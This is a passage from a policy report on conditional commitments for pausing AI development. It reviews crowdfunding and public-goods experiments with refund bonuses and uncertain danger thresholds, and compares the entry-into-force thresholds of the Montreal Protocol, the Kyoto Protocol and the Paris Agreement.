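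The field test took place around Buffalo, New York. An electricity company, Niagara Mohawk, planned to ask customers for an extra $6 a month to fund a renewable power plant and plant trees. It needed $864,000, which is what 12,000 customers would pay in a year, and promised to refund everyone if it fell short. Rose and colleagues tried to phone 206 households, and 142 completed the interview. Of these, 29 signed up, which is 20% of those interviewed, or 16% if households that refused the interview or could not finish it are counted as not signing up. The sign-ups were real, since the company was to receive the names and enrol the customers. But the company got into financial difficulty and suspended the programme before collecting any money.

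Fewer than 3.3% of customers had signed up when the company advertised the scheme through leaflets and inserts in bills. This comparison makes the contract look more effective than it was, because none of the people interviewed had heard of the scheme before the phone call. In a separate study, 5.6% to 10% of people signed up when they were fully informed about a green electricity scheme but were asked for ordinary donations. The target and the refund may explain part of the gap between those rates and Buffalo's, but it is unclear how much, because Buffalo had no comparison group that heard the offer without them.

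The interviewers also asked people about the terms, and 46% said the refund made them more interested in the scheme. However, these people were no more likely to sign up than others with similar characteristics. The minimum number of customers put off more people (27%) than it attracted (16%), though those it attracted were more likely to join.

Some people who sign up may also fail to pay. In Traverse City, Michigan, 200 households agreed to pay about $7.58 a month for a windmill. The project reached its target and the windmill was built, but about 5% of those who signed up later backed out. That figure is encouraging for contracts that people sign now and honour later, but a household saved only a few dollars a month by backing out. An AI company that resumed training while its rivals paused would gain far more.

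### Adding a bonus for signers

In *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017), Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas report the first experiment on refund bonuses, the payments that turn an assurance contract into a dominant assurance contract. Players contributed simultaneously, and the experiment varied the size of the bonus, the size of the group and what players knew. People responded to the bonus in the direction that theory predicts, but with systematic deviations. The deviations fit a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more money. A few mistakes matter little if the contract can reach its threshold without everyone, but a single mistaken refusal makes it fail if everyone must take part.

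Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, report a larger experiment that came closer to a real fundraising campaign. The players were 280 undergraduates at Purdue University, in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars ($6 in real money) for each of two projects. Each player privately learned what a project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. Everyone could see each contribution as it arrived, and nobody could withdraw one. Players took part in 20 or 30 of these campaigns and earned $26.25 on average.

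Groups with only a refund funded fewer than half of the projects, although every project was worth at least one and a half times its cost to the group as a whole. The next table compares refunds alone with several kinds of bonus. A percentage bonus is a share of what the player offered, and a fixed bonus goes to anyone who offered at least 30. The last column averages the bonuses over all projects, including successful ones, which paid none.

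| Terms if the campaign fails | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects (target 300) | Average bonus cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 | none |
| Refund plus 20%, for offers at any time | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| Refund plus 20%, for offers in the first minute | 67% | 50 | 13 |
| Refund plus 10%, for offers in the first minute | 49% | 58 | 9 |
| Refund plus a fixed 3 | 50% | 35 | 10 |
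| Refund plus a fixed 6 | 63% | 37 | 15 |

The difference in success between the two 20% bonuses is too small to be statistically reliable, but the early bonus cost the sponsor much less. Cutting the bonus to 10% removed most of the benefit. In theory, a tiny bonus is enough when everyone must contribute and every player gains from the project. These players had private valuations and could not know how much the others would pay, and they needed a larger bonus.

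With only a refund, failed campaigns fell far short of the target, and more than a fifth of the players in them gave nothing. With a 20% bonus available at any time, failed campaigns missed the target by less than a tenth on average. So the bonus mostly solved the assurance problem, but it was less effective against free-riding when contributions were close to the target.

Timing explains much of this. Cason and colleagues recorded when a single player could profitably complete the total alone. With the 20% bonus available throughout, 94% of campaigns reached that point, compared with 65% under a plain refund. But the bonus campaigns typically reached it only ten seconds before the deadline, because players who would receive a bonus on failure were in no hurry. Some players then misjudged the last few seconds. When only early offers earned the bonus, the typical campaign reached this point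 about halfway through, which left a minute to settle who would pay the rest.

Early contributions also mattered under the plain refund. The standard model predicts that the order of contributions should not affect the chance of success, because an early offer costs nothing if the campaign fails. In the experiment, however, players who saw little early giving were significantly less likely to give later. Cason and colleagues conclude that players treated early offers as a sign of whether others meant to cooperate. In the eighteenth century, Benjamin Franklin similarly advised fundraisers to first ask the people who were sure to give, then show the list of donors to the doubtful.

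This suggests that a public register of signatures would influence companies' expectations about an AI agreement. If a well-known company signed early, others might conclude that the agreement was likely to succeed, but if the register were still empty after six months, they might expect it to fail. A sponsor who pays a bonus should also reserve it for early signers, because otherwise it may encourage companies to wait.

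Even the best of these schemes failed a third of the time, the same failure rate reported for dominant assurance contracts in practice. Still, if a project in the experiment cost 273 to produce and the target was 300, the early bonus left the sponsor with slightly more profit than a plain refund did, because more projects succeeded. A pause in AI development has no such margin between cost and target to pay bonuses from.

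Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas ran the newest test of whether bonuses reduce holding out when the threshold is below full participation. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) summarises the results. Participants owned separate assets, such as neighbouring plots of land, that were worth more together. In each round, every owner decided whether to accept an offer, and the sale went ahead only if enough accepted. An owner who held out could earn more than one who sold, much as a fifth lab could gain by staying out when four others pause. By the second half of the sessions, owners who were offered a bonus sold 35% more often, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often.

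This result is the most relevant to an agreement that can go ahead without one or two companies. It shows that a bonus can help even when free-riding remains profitable. However, the sale is all or nothing, and a landowner who holds out does not threaten to undo what the others have achieved, whereas a lab that keeps training while the rest pause might.

*Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) argues that offering a bonus can also signal a good project when investors cannot judge its quality. A sponsor who expects the project to fail would expect to pay the bonus, so offering one is riskier for a bad project. A government could similarly show that it takes an AI agreement seriously by offering a bonus. The signal would be weaker than in crowdfunding, because a sum large enough to impress an AI company is small for a large state.

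### Groups that set their own terms

In the games described so far, the experimenter wrote the contract. AI companies and governments would have to write their own, and would argue about who must join and how much each must do. Three sets of experiments are relevant to these negotiations.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let players decide whether to set up an institution that punishes members who do not contribute. In theory, some players may set one up even if others stay outside and free-ride, as long as the members still gain. In the experiment, players did form institutions, which increased cooperation and earnings in their groups. But players were unwilling to form one when some of them could free-ride, even if the members would have earned more by doing so. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to concerns about fairness.

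In the five-lab game, this would mean that four labs refuse to pause because the fifth would gain more than they would, even though pausing would give them a higher payoff. If people behave as they did in the experiments, a threat to walk away when a holdout refuses to join is more credible than the theory predicts, because resentment makes people more willing to carry it out. The same resentment can also prevent an agreement that would have been worthwhile without the holdout. An executive who has to explain to shareholders why a rival is profiting from the company's restraint could well react the same way.

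Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, compared different ways of setting coalition members' obligations. When members had to contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole, few players joined, as theory predicts. Milder obligations did not attract more members, although theory predicts that they will. Letting every member propose a minimum contribution and binding all of them to the lowest proposal substantially raised both membership and contributions.

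These results are a reason to doubt the earlier assumption that a mild measure would bring in the fifth lab, the one that would not accept a strict pause. Players seem to have cared about how the group set the terms as well as what the terms required of them. The lowest-proposal rule protects each member from having to do more than it offered, which may be why people were willing to join. But it also lets one member reduce everybody's obligation to almost nothing, and in a group of rival AI companies, at least one might be tempted to do so.

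Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings*, let each player set their own threshold by saying "I will contribute if at least k of us contribute". The mechanism then finds the largest group whose conditions are all satisfied. In their experiment, this led to higher contributions than ordinary voluntary giving.

In an example with five labs, lab A will pause if at least three labs do, labs B, C and D will each pause if at least four do, and lab E refuses outright. A, B, C and D then pause, because their conditions are all met. Changing D's condition alone would prevent this. If D required all five labs, it would drop out because E has refused. That would leave three labs, too few for B and C, so they would drop out too. A would then be alone and would not pause either.

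This is the circular pledge from the start of the report, stated precisely enough to compute the answer. The companies would not have to agree on a single threshold, and the number in each pledge would make clear what that company was really asking for. The scheme needs an administrator who can bind the companies to their statements, and it has no effect on a company that prefers racing to any pause.

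All of this assumes that members keep their promises. In *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, McEvoy and colleagues (2011) let members break their commitments and made them pay for a third party to enforce them. In theory, the extra cost should lead to larger coalitions that provide more, because a coalition needs more members to be worthwhile. In the experiment, however, groups provided less than when compliance was automatic, because larger coalitions were harder to assemble and a significant number of members cheated.

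### A danger point that nobody knows

In the games above, players knew how much they had to raise. AI has a second threshold, the point at which a system becomes dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows where it is. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012).

Students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at 10 cents each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost every member €15. Before buying, players could propose a target for the group and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

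Nearly all groups in this situation should be able to cooperate, and most did. If everybody buys 15 chips, the group just reaches the threshold of 150. A player who then buys one chip fewer saves €1 but loses €15, so this is an assurance game.

In another version, the danger point was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and players learned it only after they had chosen. The average was still 150, but at 150 chips, one more chip now cut the risk of catastrophe by only about one percentage point. The chip cost €1 and was worth 20 cents to the player who bought it, 15 cents from the lower risk and the 5 cents that every chip paid. It was worth €2 to the group of ten, so the game became a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation collapsed, and the groups ran into the catastrophe. They still made proposals and pledges, but failed to act on them.

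Barrett and Dannenberg also ran the experiment with the danger point fixed at 150 and an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20. This uncertainty did little harm to cooperation, while uncertainty about the danger point did much more. So the parties to an agreement may not need to agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, as long as they all think it bad enough to avoid.

With these payoffs, a €1 chip is worth buying for a selfish player only if it cuts the risk by more than about 6 percentage points, which happens when the possible danger points span fewer than about 16 chips. In a later experiment, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of this range. Groups often stayed out of danger when the range was narrow but almost always crossed the danger point when it was wide, and the change was sharp rather than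 gradual.

AI is surely on the wrong side of such a divide at present, because researchers disagree about whether a catastrophic loss of control would come with the next generation of models, much later or never. A company deciding whether to train another model can tell itself that this one is probably safe, and it may be right. If every company reasons this way each time, the risk adds up even though no single decision looks reckless. The experiments could also explain why companies and governments might sincerely endorse a common goal and then fail to act on it.

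The analogy is imperfect because a player in the game can make up for another's stinginess by buying more chips, whereas a single AI lab could cross the danger point even if four others paused. A holdout is therefore more dangerous for everybody in AI development. However, the decisions of a lab close to the frontier affect its own risk more than those of a player with one chip in 150, so the lab has a stronger selfish reason to be careful.

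Better tests for dangerous capabilities could narrow the range. If the divide in the experiments also applies to AI companies, modest improvements might have no effect on cooperation until the tests became accurate enough, and then cooperation might become much easier. The benefit would also depend on the companies believing the same test results.

The parties could also set their own line. For example, five labs could agree that the pause ends for all of them as soon as any one trains a model above a stated size. Each lab would then know exactly which step would end the agreement, as the players did when the danger point was fixed at 150. A lab that took that step would lose only the pause, so this works only for labs that value the pause. As with any lapse clause, the other labs may not carry out the threat to end the pause.

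### How far the results carry over

The players in most of these experiments were students, and the stakes were small. In the Purdue experiment, a funded project was worth between 40 cents and $2 to each player. A company that gives up months of progress could lose billions of dollars, and its executives have lawyers, boards and competitors to think about. Larger stakes might make them calculate more carefully and behave more as the theory predicts, with fewer careless failures but also less of the warm glow and fairness that influenced the students.

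The Purdue students played at least 20 rounds and could learn from each one, whereas the companies might get only one serious attempt at an agreement. Despite this practice, the success rate fell over time in every version, as players increasingly waited for the final seconds. The classroom and Buffalo tests asked for a single decision, which is closer to the companies' situation, but they have the weakest comparisons.

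The players were also roughly equal. Some valued a project more than others, but none held 40% of the group's resources or could block the project alone at the outset. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a pivotal party would use its veto to bargain. Players also lost nothing when others earned more, whereas in a race one company's gain is often a competitor's loss. A company in a race would therefore be more tempted to stay out of an agreement, and would be hurt more by joining one while a competitor stayed out.

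Each player at Purdue knew what a project was worth to them, and every project was worth funding. Cason and colleagues chose this to isolate the difficulty of coordinating. AI companies do not know what a pause is worth to them, and some may believe it would leave them worse off. A bonus might then attract signers who want the agreement to fail so that they can collect the money.

Some of the simplifications in these experiments make cooperation harder. Rose and colleagues forbade their students to talk to each other, and the Purdue players communicated only through the amounts they offered. Companies and governments can negotiate for months, explain their refusals and trade concessions. They will also deal with one another after the agreement, which gives them more ways to reward cooperation and punish cheating. An AI agreement could therefore be more or less likely to succeed than the laboratory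 groups were. Comparisons between versions of the same game, such as the gain from adding a bonus, are more useful than the success rates because the students and stakes were similar in both versions.

The most serious gap in these experiments is what happens after the threshold is met. When a Purdue group reached its target, the software took the money, and no player could secretly take it back. An AI pause has to hold for months after the last company signs, while each company wonders whether the others are training a model in an uninspected data centre. McEvoy and colleagues allowed players to break their commitments, but the players knew that an enforcer existed and what it cost. A rival that can hide its cheating for half a year, and might be decisively ahead when it is caught, is a harder problem than any these groups faced.

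## Treaties that took effect at a share of the problem: Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement could each take effect only after a minimum number of parties had joined, including enough to account for a minimum share of the emissions or consumption the treaty aimed to cut. This kind of threshold suits parties of unequal size, because neither a few large states nor many small ones can bring the treaty into force alone.

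A state counts once it ratifies the treaty. By signing, it only declares that it means to join. It ratifies later, often after a vote at home, by depositing a formal document with the Secretary-General of the United Nations, who keeps the register for all three treaties. Once both conditions hold, the treaty enters into force after a short delay.

| | Montreal Protocol, Article 16 | Kyoto Protocol, Article 25 | Paris Agreement, Article 21 |
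|---|---|---|---|
| Members required | 11 | 55 | 55 |
| Share required | two thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions | 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions |
| Baseline | 1986 | 1990 | latest figures that each state had reported by the date of adoption |
| Adopted | 16 September 1987 | 11 December 1997 | 12 December 2015 |
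| Open for signature from | 16 September 1987 | 16 March 1998 | 22 April 2016 |
| In force | 1 January 1989 | 16 February 2005 | 4 November 2016 |

### Montreal and its 1986 baseline

The Montreal Protocol controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. Under the original text, published in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), members promised to hold their CFC consumption (production plus imports minus exports) at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998.

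Under Article 16, the Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if states had met both thresholds by then. Otherwise, it would take effect on the ninetieth day after they met them. Mexico ratified first, on 31 March 1988, and the United States followed three weeks later. The number of ratifications passed eleven in mid-October, which left only the share threshold to meet. The Soviet Union ratified on 10 November. The European Community and several of its members, including Britain and West Germany, ratified on 16 December, sixteen days before the deadline.

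A party could block the Protocol from taking effect on its own only if it had more than a third of world consumption. The Protocol doesn't list shares, but the United States and the Community each accounted for roughly a third. If either had stayed out, almost every other consumer would have had to join. The Community's ratification did not count in addition to those of its member states, so the same consumption could not be counted twice.

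The word "estimated" in the clause was useful too. Members had up to three months after joining to report their 1986 figures, so official data would have come too late to show whether the Protocol could take effect. Because an estimate was enough, no state could delay the treaty by withholding its statistics.

The Protocol used 1986 as the base year for both the cuts and the threshold. Negotiators finished the text in 1987, too late for producers to raise their 1986 output in response, but producers had expected an agreement for years. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, looked for signs that producers had increased output in advance. Because most countries' figures were confidential, the researchers could compare only the United States with all the other producers in the data, who were mainly European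 and Japanese. They estimated how strongly each side's output responded to the other's.

Between 1958 and 1974, producers outside the United States made 1.06 extra tons of CFCs for each extra ton that American producers made. Between 1983 and 1987, during the treaty talks, they made 1.78. American producers' response to each extra ton made abroad fell from 0.84 to 0.58 tons. Auffhammer and his colleagues estimate that the net effect was about 200,000 extra tons in the years just before the treaty, or roughly 1% of all CFCs made up to then.

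The 200,000 tons should be treated with caution because it measures the change from before 1975, so it includes a shift that came before the negotiations. The response outside the United States had already reached 1.69 in 1975–82, when the United States was banning most CFC spray cans and nobody was yet negotiating binding limits. Part of the rise may reflect foreign companies taking over a market that American ones were leaving, an explanation Auffhammer and colleagues also give.

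The incentive still exists. A country that expands before the baseline year gets a higher ceiling, and a country that cut back early, as the United States had, must make its percentage cuts from a lower level. When the same baseline determines which countries can bring the treaty into force, expanding also gives a country a larger share and therefore more bargaining power.

Even with a baseline year in the past, the Montreal Protocol had to deal with unfinished factories. Article 2 let a state add to its 1986 production the output of factories it was already building, or had contracted for, before 16 September 1987. The state had to finish them by the end of 1990, and its consumption could not rise above half a kilogram per person. An agreement based on compute would also have to settle how to count half-built data centres.

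### Why outsiders joined Montreal

A threshold gives a state no reason to join once the treaty can take effect without its ratification. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave such states a reason. Article 4 required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of entry into force. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-members. Richer members could, but they could no longer subtract these exports when calculating their consumption, so every ton they sold to a non-member counted against their own limit.

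Members also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing them from non-members. They would then consider banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. A non-member could avoid the import bans without ratifying if it proved that it met the Protocol's limits. Countries could not get easier terms by waiting, because Article 17 required late joiners to take on immediately every obligation that then applied to the founders.

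Barrett gives these trade restrictions much of the credit for the Protocol's success. An invented example shows how they could work with the threshold. Ten countries all trade with one another, and each trading link is worth 1 to each side. The treaty ends all trade between members and outsiders. A country that stays outside saves 3 by not giving up CFCs, which is the cost of giving them up minus its own benefit from doing so.

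| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |

A country does better outside the treaty when fewer than six others have joined and better inside when more than six have, so six is the tipping point. Each new member makes staying out less attractive for the rest. Without the trade ban, staying out would be worth 3 more than joining in every row.

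The trade ban alone would not get the treaty started, because the first country to join would lose 12. If the treaty takes effect only once eight countries have ratified it, early ratifiers risk nothing, and the two countries still outside then gain 4 each by joining. The threshold gets the group past the membership levels at which a country loses by joining, and the trade ban makes full membership stable.

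Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, say that the negotiators based Montreal's minimum participation level on the tipping point. But the Protocol gives no reason for setting the level at two thirds, and it requires the same majority for several later votes, so the negotiators may just have chosen a familiar number.

According to Barrett, members never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. The threat was believable because members had their own reasons to carry it out. If CFC production had moved to countries outside the treaty, members would have lost the business with no benefit to the ozone layer. Experts later decided that a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them was impracticable, and members never adopted it.

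Countries outside a treaty can also retaliate against its trade restrictions. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, countries impose tariffs on those that don't contribute to a global public good. If the non-contributors aren't allowed to retaliate, the combined game can take several forms, including one in which contributing is best whatever the others do. If they are allowed to, the game is either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game in which the good outcome is the riskier one to aim for. Montreal's restrictions covered a narrow class of goods, which probably made a wider trade war less tempting. Restrictions on chips or AI services would affect far more of the economy.

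There is some statistical evidence that countries joined treaties because others did. In *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, Wagner (2016) modelled ratification as a game in which every government decides in each period whether to join, and used ratification dates to estimate whether one country's joining hurries or delays the others. Barrett and Dannenberg report that early adoption of Montreal by some countries caused others to adopt it.

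An estimate like this relies on a model to tell influence from coincidence, since governments that read the same alarming science may well ratify at about the same time. Europe's ratifications also came close together because the Community declared, when it signed, that it assumed all its member states would join.

### Other explanations for Montreal's success

Barrett says that the starting conditions for protecting the ozone layer were "unusually favourable". One advantage was that the chemical industry was concentrated. The main producers in Auffhammer and colleagues' data came from eight countries, and countries with only subsidiaries of these producers made less than 15% of world output in 1986. Governments could find out fairly easily who made CFCs, and they had few companies to persuade.

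The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* says it was also clear by 1986 that the industry could supply substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, thought it could have suitable ones within five years, given the right market conditions. In March 1988, a month before the United States ratified and nine months before the Protocol took effect, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. It did not wait for the threshold to be met, but governments had already agreed on the text, and a coming worldwide limit on CFCs was the sort of market condition DuPont had in mind. The prospect of substitutes therefore helped to produce the treaty, which in turn encouraged their development.

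American self-interest, more than any other explanation, suggests that the threshold played a smaller role in the Montreal Protocol. The United States had banned CFCs in nonessential spray cans in 1978. Late in 1986, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users dropped its opposition and supported international regulation. European competitors believed that the Americans were ahead in developing substitutes. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that, by the calculations of the time, the benefits of acting exceeded the costs for most countries, and some influential states would have gained even by acting alone.

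If that is right, the largest player was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The trade ban would have mattered mainly for smaller countries that might have become havens for CFC production, and the threshold would have solved a fairly easy problem. The parallel in AI would be a leading country that wanted to restrain its own AI development regardless of what its rivals did.

In 1990 members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying. Rich countries had contributed 2.27 billion dollars by July 2007. The fund cannot explain why the treaty took effect, because the treaty was already in force by 1990. It also had 58 parties by then, with 90% of the world's CFC use, according to the Centre for Public Impact. The fund affected countries that used few CFCs at the time but would have used many more as they grew richer. The original text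 had offered them only vague promises of assistance and a ten-year delay, provided that they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person.

Montreal also became much stricter after it began. The amended *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987)* replaces the planned 50% cut with an end to CFC consumption in industrialised countries by 1996. Members could vote to tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and the result bound even those who voted against it. At first, such a vote needed two thirds of the members present, representing at least half of all members' total consumption. Later, members replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

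The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre singles out this ability to adapt to new science. C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol* credits the treaty with phasing out more than 98% of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting substances. But *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* notes some uncertainty about how much the treaty itself sped up the fall.

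### Kyoto and the Russian veto

European governments tried conditional climate pledges before Kyoto, without success. In 1992 the European Community proposed a package that included a carbon and energy tax, on condition that the other rich countries adopted the same tax. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Ahead of the Kyoto conference, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did, and they refused again. These were circular pledges of the kind that AI companies now make, and their failure was predictable.

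Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries accepted limits that would cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels during 2008 to 2012. Under Article 25, the Protocol would take effect on the ninetieth day after at least 55 parties to the parent climate convention had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

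The share therefore left out the developing world and every gas except carbon dioxide. The count of 55 countries was easy to reach because most of the countries that could ratify had no emission limit to meet. Barrett argues that China, India and the other developing countries took part only because the Protocol didn't require them to cut anything. The count reached 55 in May 2002, when the share was still far below its threshold.

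| Party | Share of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| European Union (15 members at the time) | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| Canada | 3.3% |
| Australia | 2.1% |
| All others | 8.4% |

While every country was still willing to join, the treaty could lose 45 percentage points of the emissions share and still take effect, so not even the United States had a veto. In March 2001, President George W. Bush rejected the Protocol. That left 63.9%, so the treaty could lose only 8.9 more points, and Russia, with 17.4%, could now block it. The European Union could block it too, but it wanted the treaty and so gained little leverage.

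Japan, at 8.5%, fell less than half a point short of a veto. When Australia announced in 2002 that it would not ratify, the margin shrank to 6.8 points, which would have given Japan a veto if it had not already ratified. By 2003 the countries that had ratified held about 44%. The remaining small countries could not make up the difference even together, so the treaty's entry into force depended on Russia.

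Russia had favorable terms under the Protocol before it held any veto. Its emissions limit, set after the Soviet economy had collapsed, was its 1990 level, and in 2005 its emissions were still 28.7% below that. It could sell the unused allowance to countries that exceeded their limits. Critics called this surplus "hot air" because selling it would not reduce anyone's emissions. Barrett says Russia took part because of the surplus.

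After the United States left, Russia asked for more concessions. At a conference in Marrakesh in November 2001, the other governments nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from about 17 to 33 million tons of carbon a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed on terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin said the same day that the Union had met Russia halfway and that this was bound to help Russia's attitude to Kyoto. Russia ratified that November, which raised the total to 61.6%, and the Protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

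The American exit gave Russia its veto, but it also lowered the value of Russia's surplus allowances by removing the country most likely to need a lot of them. Canada and Japan also gained. They were worried that industry would move to countries without limits, so they made generous credits for their own forests and land a condition of ratifying, and got them. Barrett concludes that these concessions secured participation by reducing the Protocol's overall effect.

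The choice of 1990 as the baseline year helped decide who had this power. A rough estimate for a 2005 baseline comes from applying the changes in each country's total greenhouse gases, which Barrett lists, to the 1990 shares. The American share rises to about 42% and Russia's falls to about 12%. Without the United States, the other countries would have held 58%, only about 3 points above the threshold. Canada and Japan would have had vetoes alongside Russia and the European Union. If Australia had also stayed out, the treaty would have needed practically every other industrialised country. A recent baseline describes the present problem better, but it gives a larger share to the party whose emissions have grown most, which in Kyoto's case was the United States, which withdrew.

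Kyoto's ratification threshold worked as written, but it put no pressure on the United States, which lost nothing by staying out. Within a year of the Kyoto conference, Barrett (1998) warned in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* that the agreement might not deliver the reductions it promised. Ten years later he judged that making the limits depend on enough countries ratifying had done little to change behaviour.

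Joining Kyoto didn't guarantee that a country would meet its limit either. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above its limit. Under the compliance rules, a country that emitted 100 tons too much had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But each country's next limit required its consent, so it could cancel the penalty by insisting on a loose limit. The rules were also not legally binding, because that required an amendment, which the parties never adopted.

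Barrett contrasts this with the dispute over the tariffs that the United States put on imported steel in 2002. After the World Trade Organization ruled against the steel tariffs, the European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive American goods such as Florida citrus, and the United States backed down before they took effect. The European Union, as the injured party, could impose this penalty by itself, and it would have fallen only on the United States.

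### Paris, where every state set its own target

The Paris negotiators kept Kyoto's number, 55, for both conditions but counted emissions from the whole world. Article 21 requires at least 55 parties that together account for an estimated 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions, and the agreement takes effect on the thirtieth day after both conditions are met. Instead of a common baseline year, it uses the most recent figure each government had reported by the day of adoption. The figures therefore came from different years, and some were long out of date, but nobody could change them during the count.

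China had about 20% of emissions on that list and the United States about 18%. The agreement needed 55%, so the two countries could not have blocked it even together, though with Russia (7.5%) they just could have. China and the United States formally joined together on 3 September 2016, contributing 38 of the 55 points. India followed on 2 October. The European Union sped up its ratification, and on 5 October it and several of its members joined, taking the total past 55%. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption.

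By ratifying the Paris Agreement on the same day, the United States and China brought it closer to the threshold for taking effect. They also removed an excuse, since for years each had been able to cite the other as a reason to hold back. The European Union and others then had reason to hurry, because the first meeting of members was about to take place and latecomers would have had no vote.

But the main reason Paris took effect so quickly was that joining required little of states. Each state writes its own target, called a nationally determined contribution. It must report on its progress and submit a new target every five years, but the agreement doesn't oblige it to reach the target or penalize it for missing it. A country that would have refused a strict limit could ratify and choose an easy one. In the terms used earlier for the five labs, Paris has wide membership rather than strict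 terms, and a state that sets its own target can free-ride without staying outside the agreement.

The Paris Agreement also has no penalty for staying out. Barrett and Dannenberg note that an early draft included several options on trade measures, one of which would have allowed such measures at members' request, and that no climate agreement up to 2019 contained a link to trade. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* contrasts this with the Montreal Protocol, under which each new member shrank the market for refrigerants still open to outsiders.

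The threshold could not keep the United States in the agreement either. President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that it would leave. A member had to wait three years after the agreement entered into force before giving notice, and then another year, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020. If the threshold had still not been met when Trump took office in 2017, his administration could have withdrawn the US ratification before the agreement became binding. Because the agreement entered into force quickly, the United States remained a formal member for almost four more years, though for most of that time its government did not intend to meet its target.

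President Joe Biden brought the United States back into the Paris Agreement in February 2021. Trump gave notice of a second withdrawal on 27 January 2025, and *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that it took effect on 27 January 2026.

Neither departure changed the other members' obligations, because an entry-into-force clause counts members only once. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty does not end because membership later drops below the number it needed to start, unless its text provides for this. Even a clause ending the treaty if its members' share fell below 55% would have had no effect, since the remaining countries still held about 82% of the listed emissions. The American exit would have ended the treaty only if the required share had been above 82%, and at that level the United States could have prevented the treaty from starting.

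### Separating the threshold from the penalties

Kyoto and Paris had almost the same threshold clause, but Kyoto took more than seven years to enter into force and Paris took less than eleven months. The difference came from what the treaties required of their members and whether the largest emitter wanted to join. Montreal required real cuts, as Kyoto did, and entered into force in fifteen months, but it also penalized non-members, covered an industry with few producers and had US support. With only three treaties and at least four differences between them, it isn't possible to tell how much each difference contributed to Montreal's success. The three treaties differ least in their thresholds.

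A laboratory experiment can at least hold the penalty fixed while changing the rule for when it takes effect. Barrett and Dannenberg did this with a game in which players could make free trade conditional on contributing to a public good. In one version, a single vote put the whole group into the linked game, while in the other, the link took effect only if a majority as large as the tipping point voted for it. Groups with the threshold tried linking less often, but they were more likely to succeed when they tried, and they earned more overall. The advantage was greatest when the gains from trade were small compared with those from the public good. A threshold therefore seems to make a penalty safer to use, but also to prevent some agreements from starting.

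Other treaties have combined the two. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* cites MARPOL, the agreement against pollution from ships, which works through access to ports. Coastal states had their own reasons to turn away tankers that did not meet its standard, and each port that did so made such tankers less useful. More than 99% of oil now travels in ships that comply.

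The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which are greenhouse gases. It set separate ratification thresholds for limiting these gases and for punishing non-members. The limits needed twenty ratifications and took effect on 1 January 2019. The ban on trade with non-members needs seventy and cannot begin before 2033, so countries that were slow to ratify had years to join before it applied. The Institute of Directors piece says that this made ratifying in every country's interest, and that the amendment won strong support from both parties in the US Senate.

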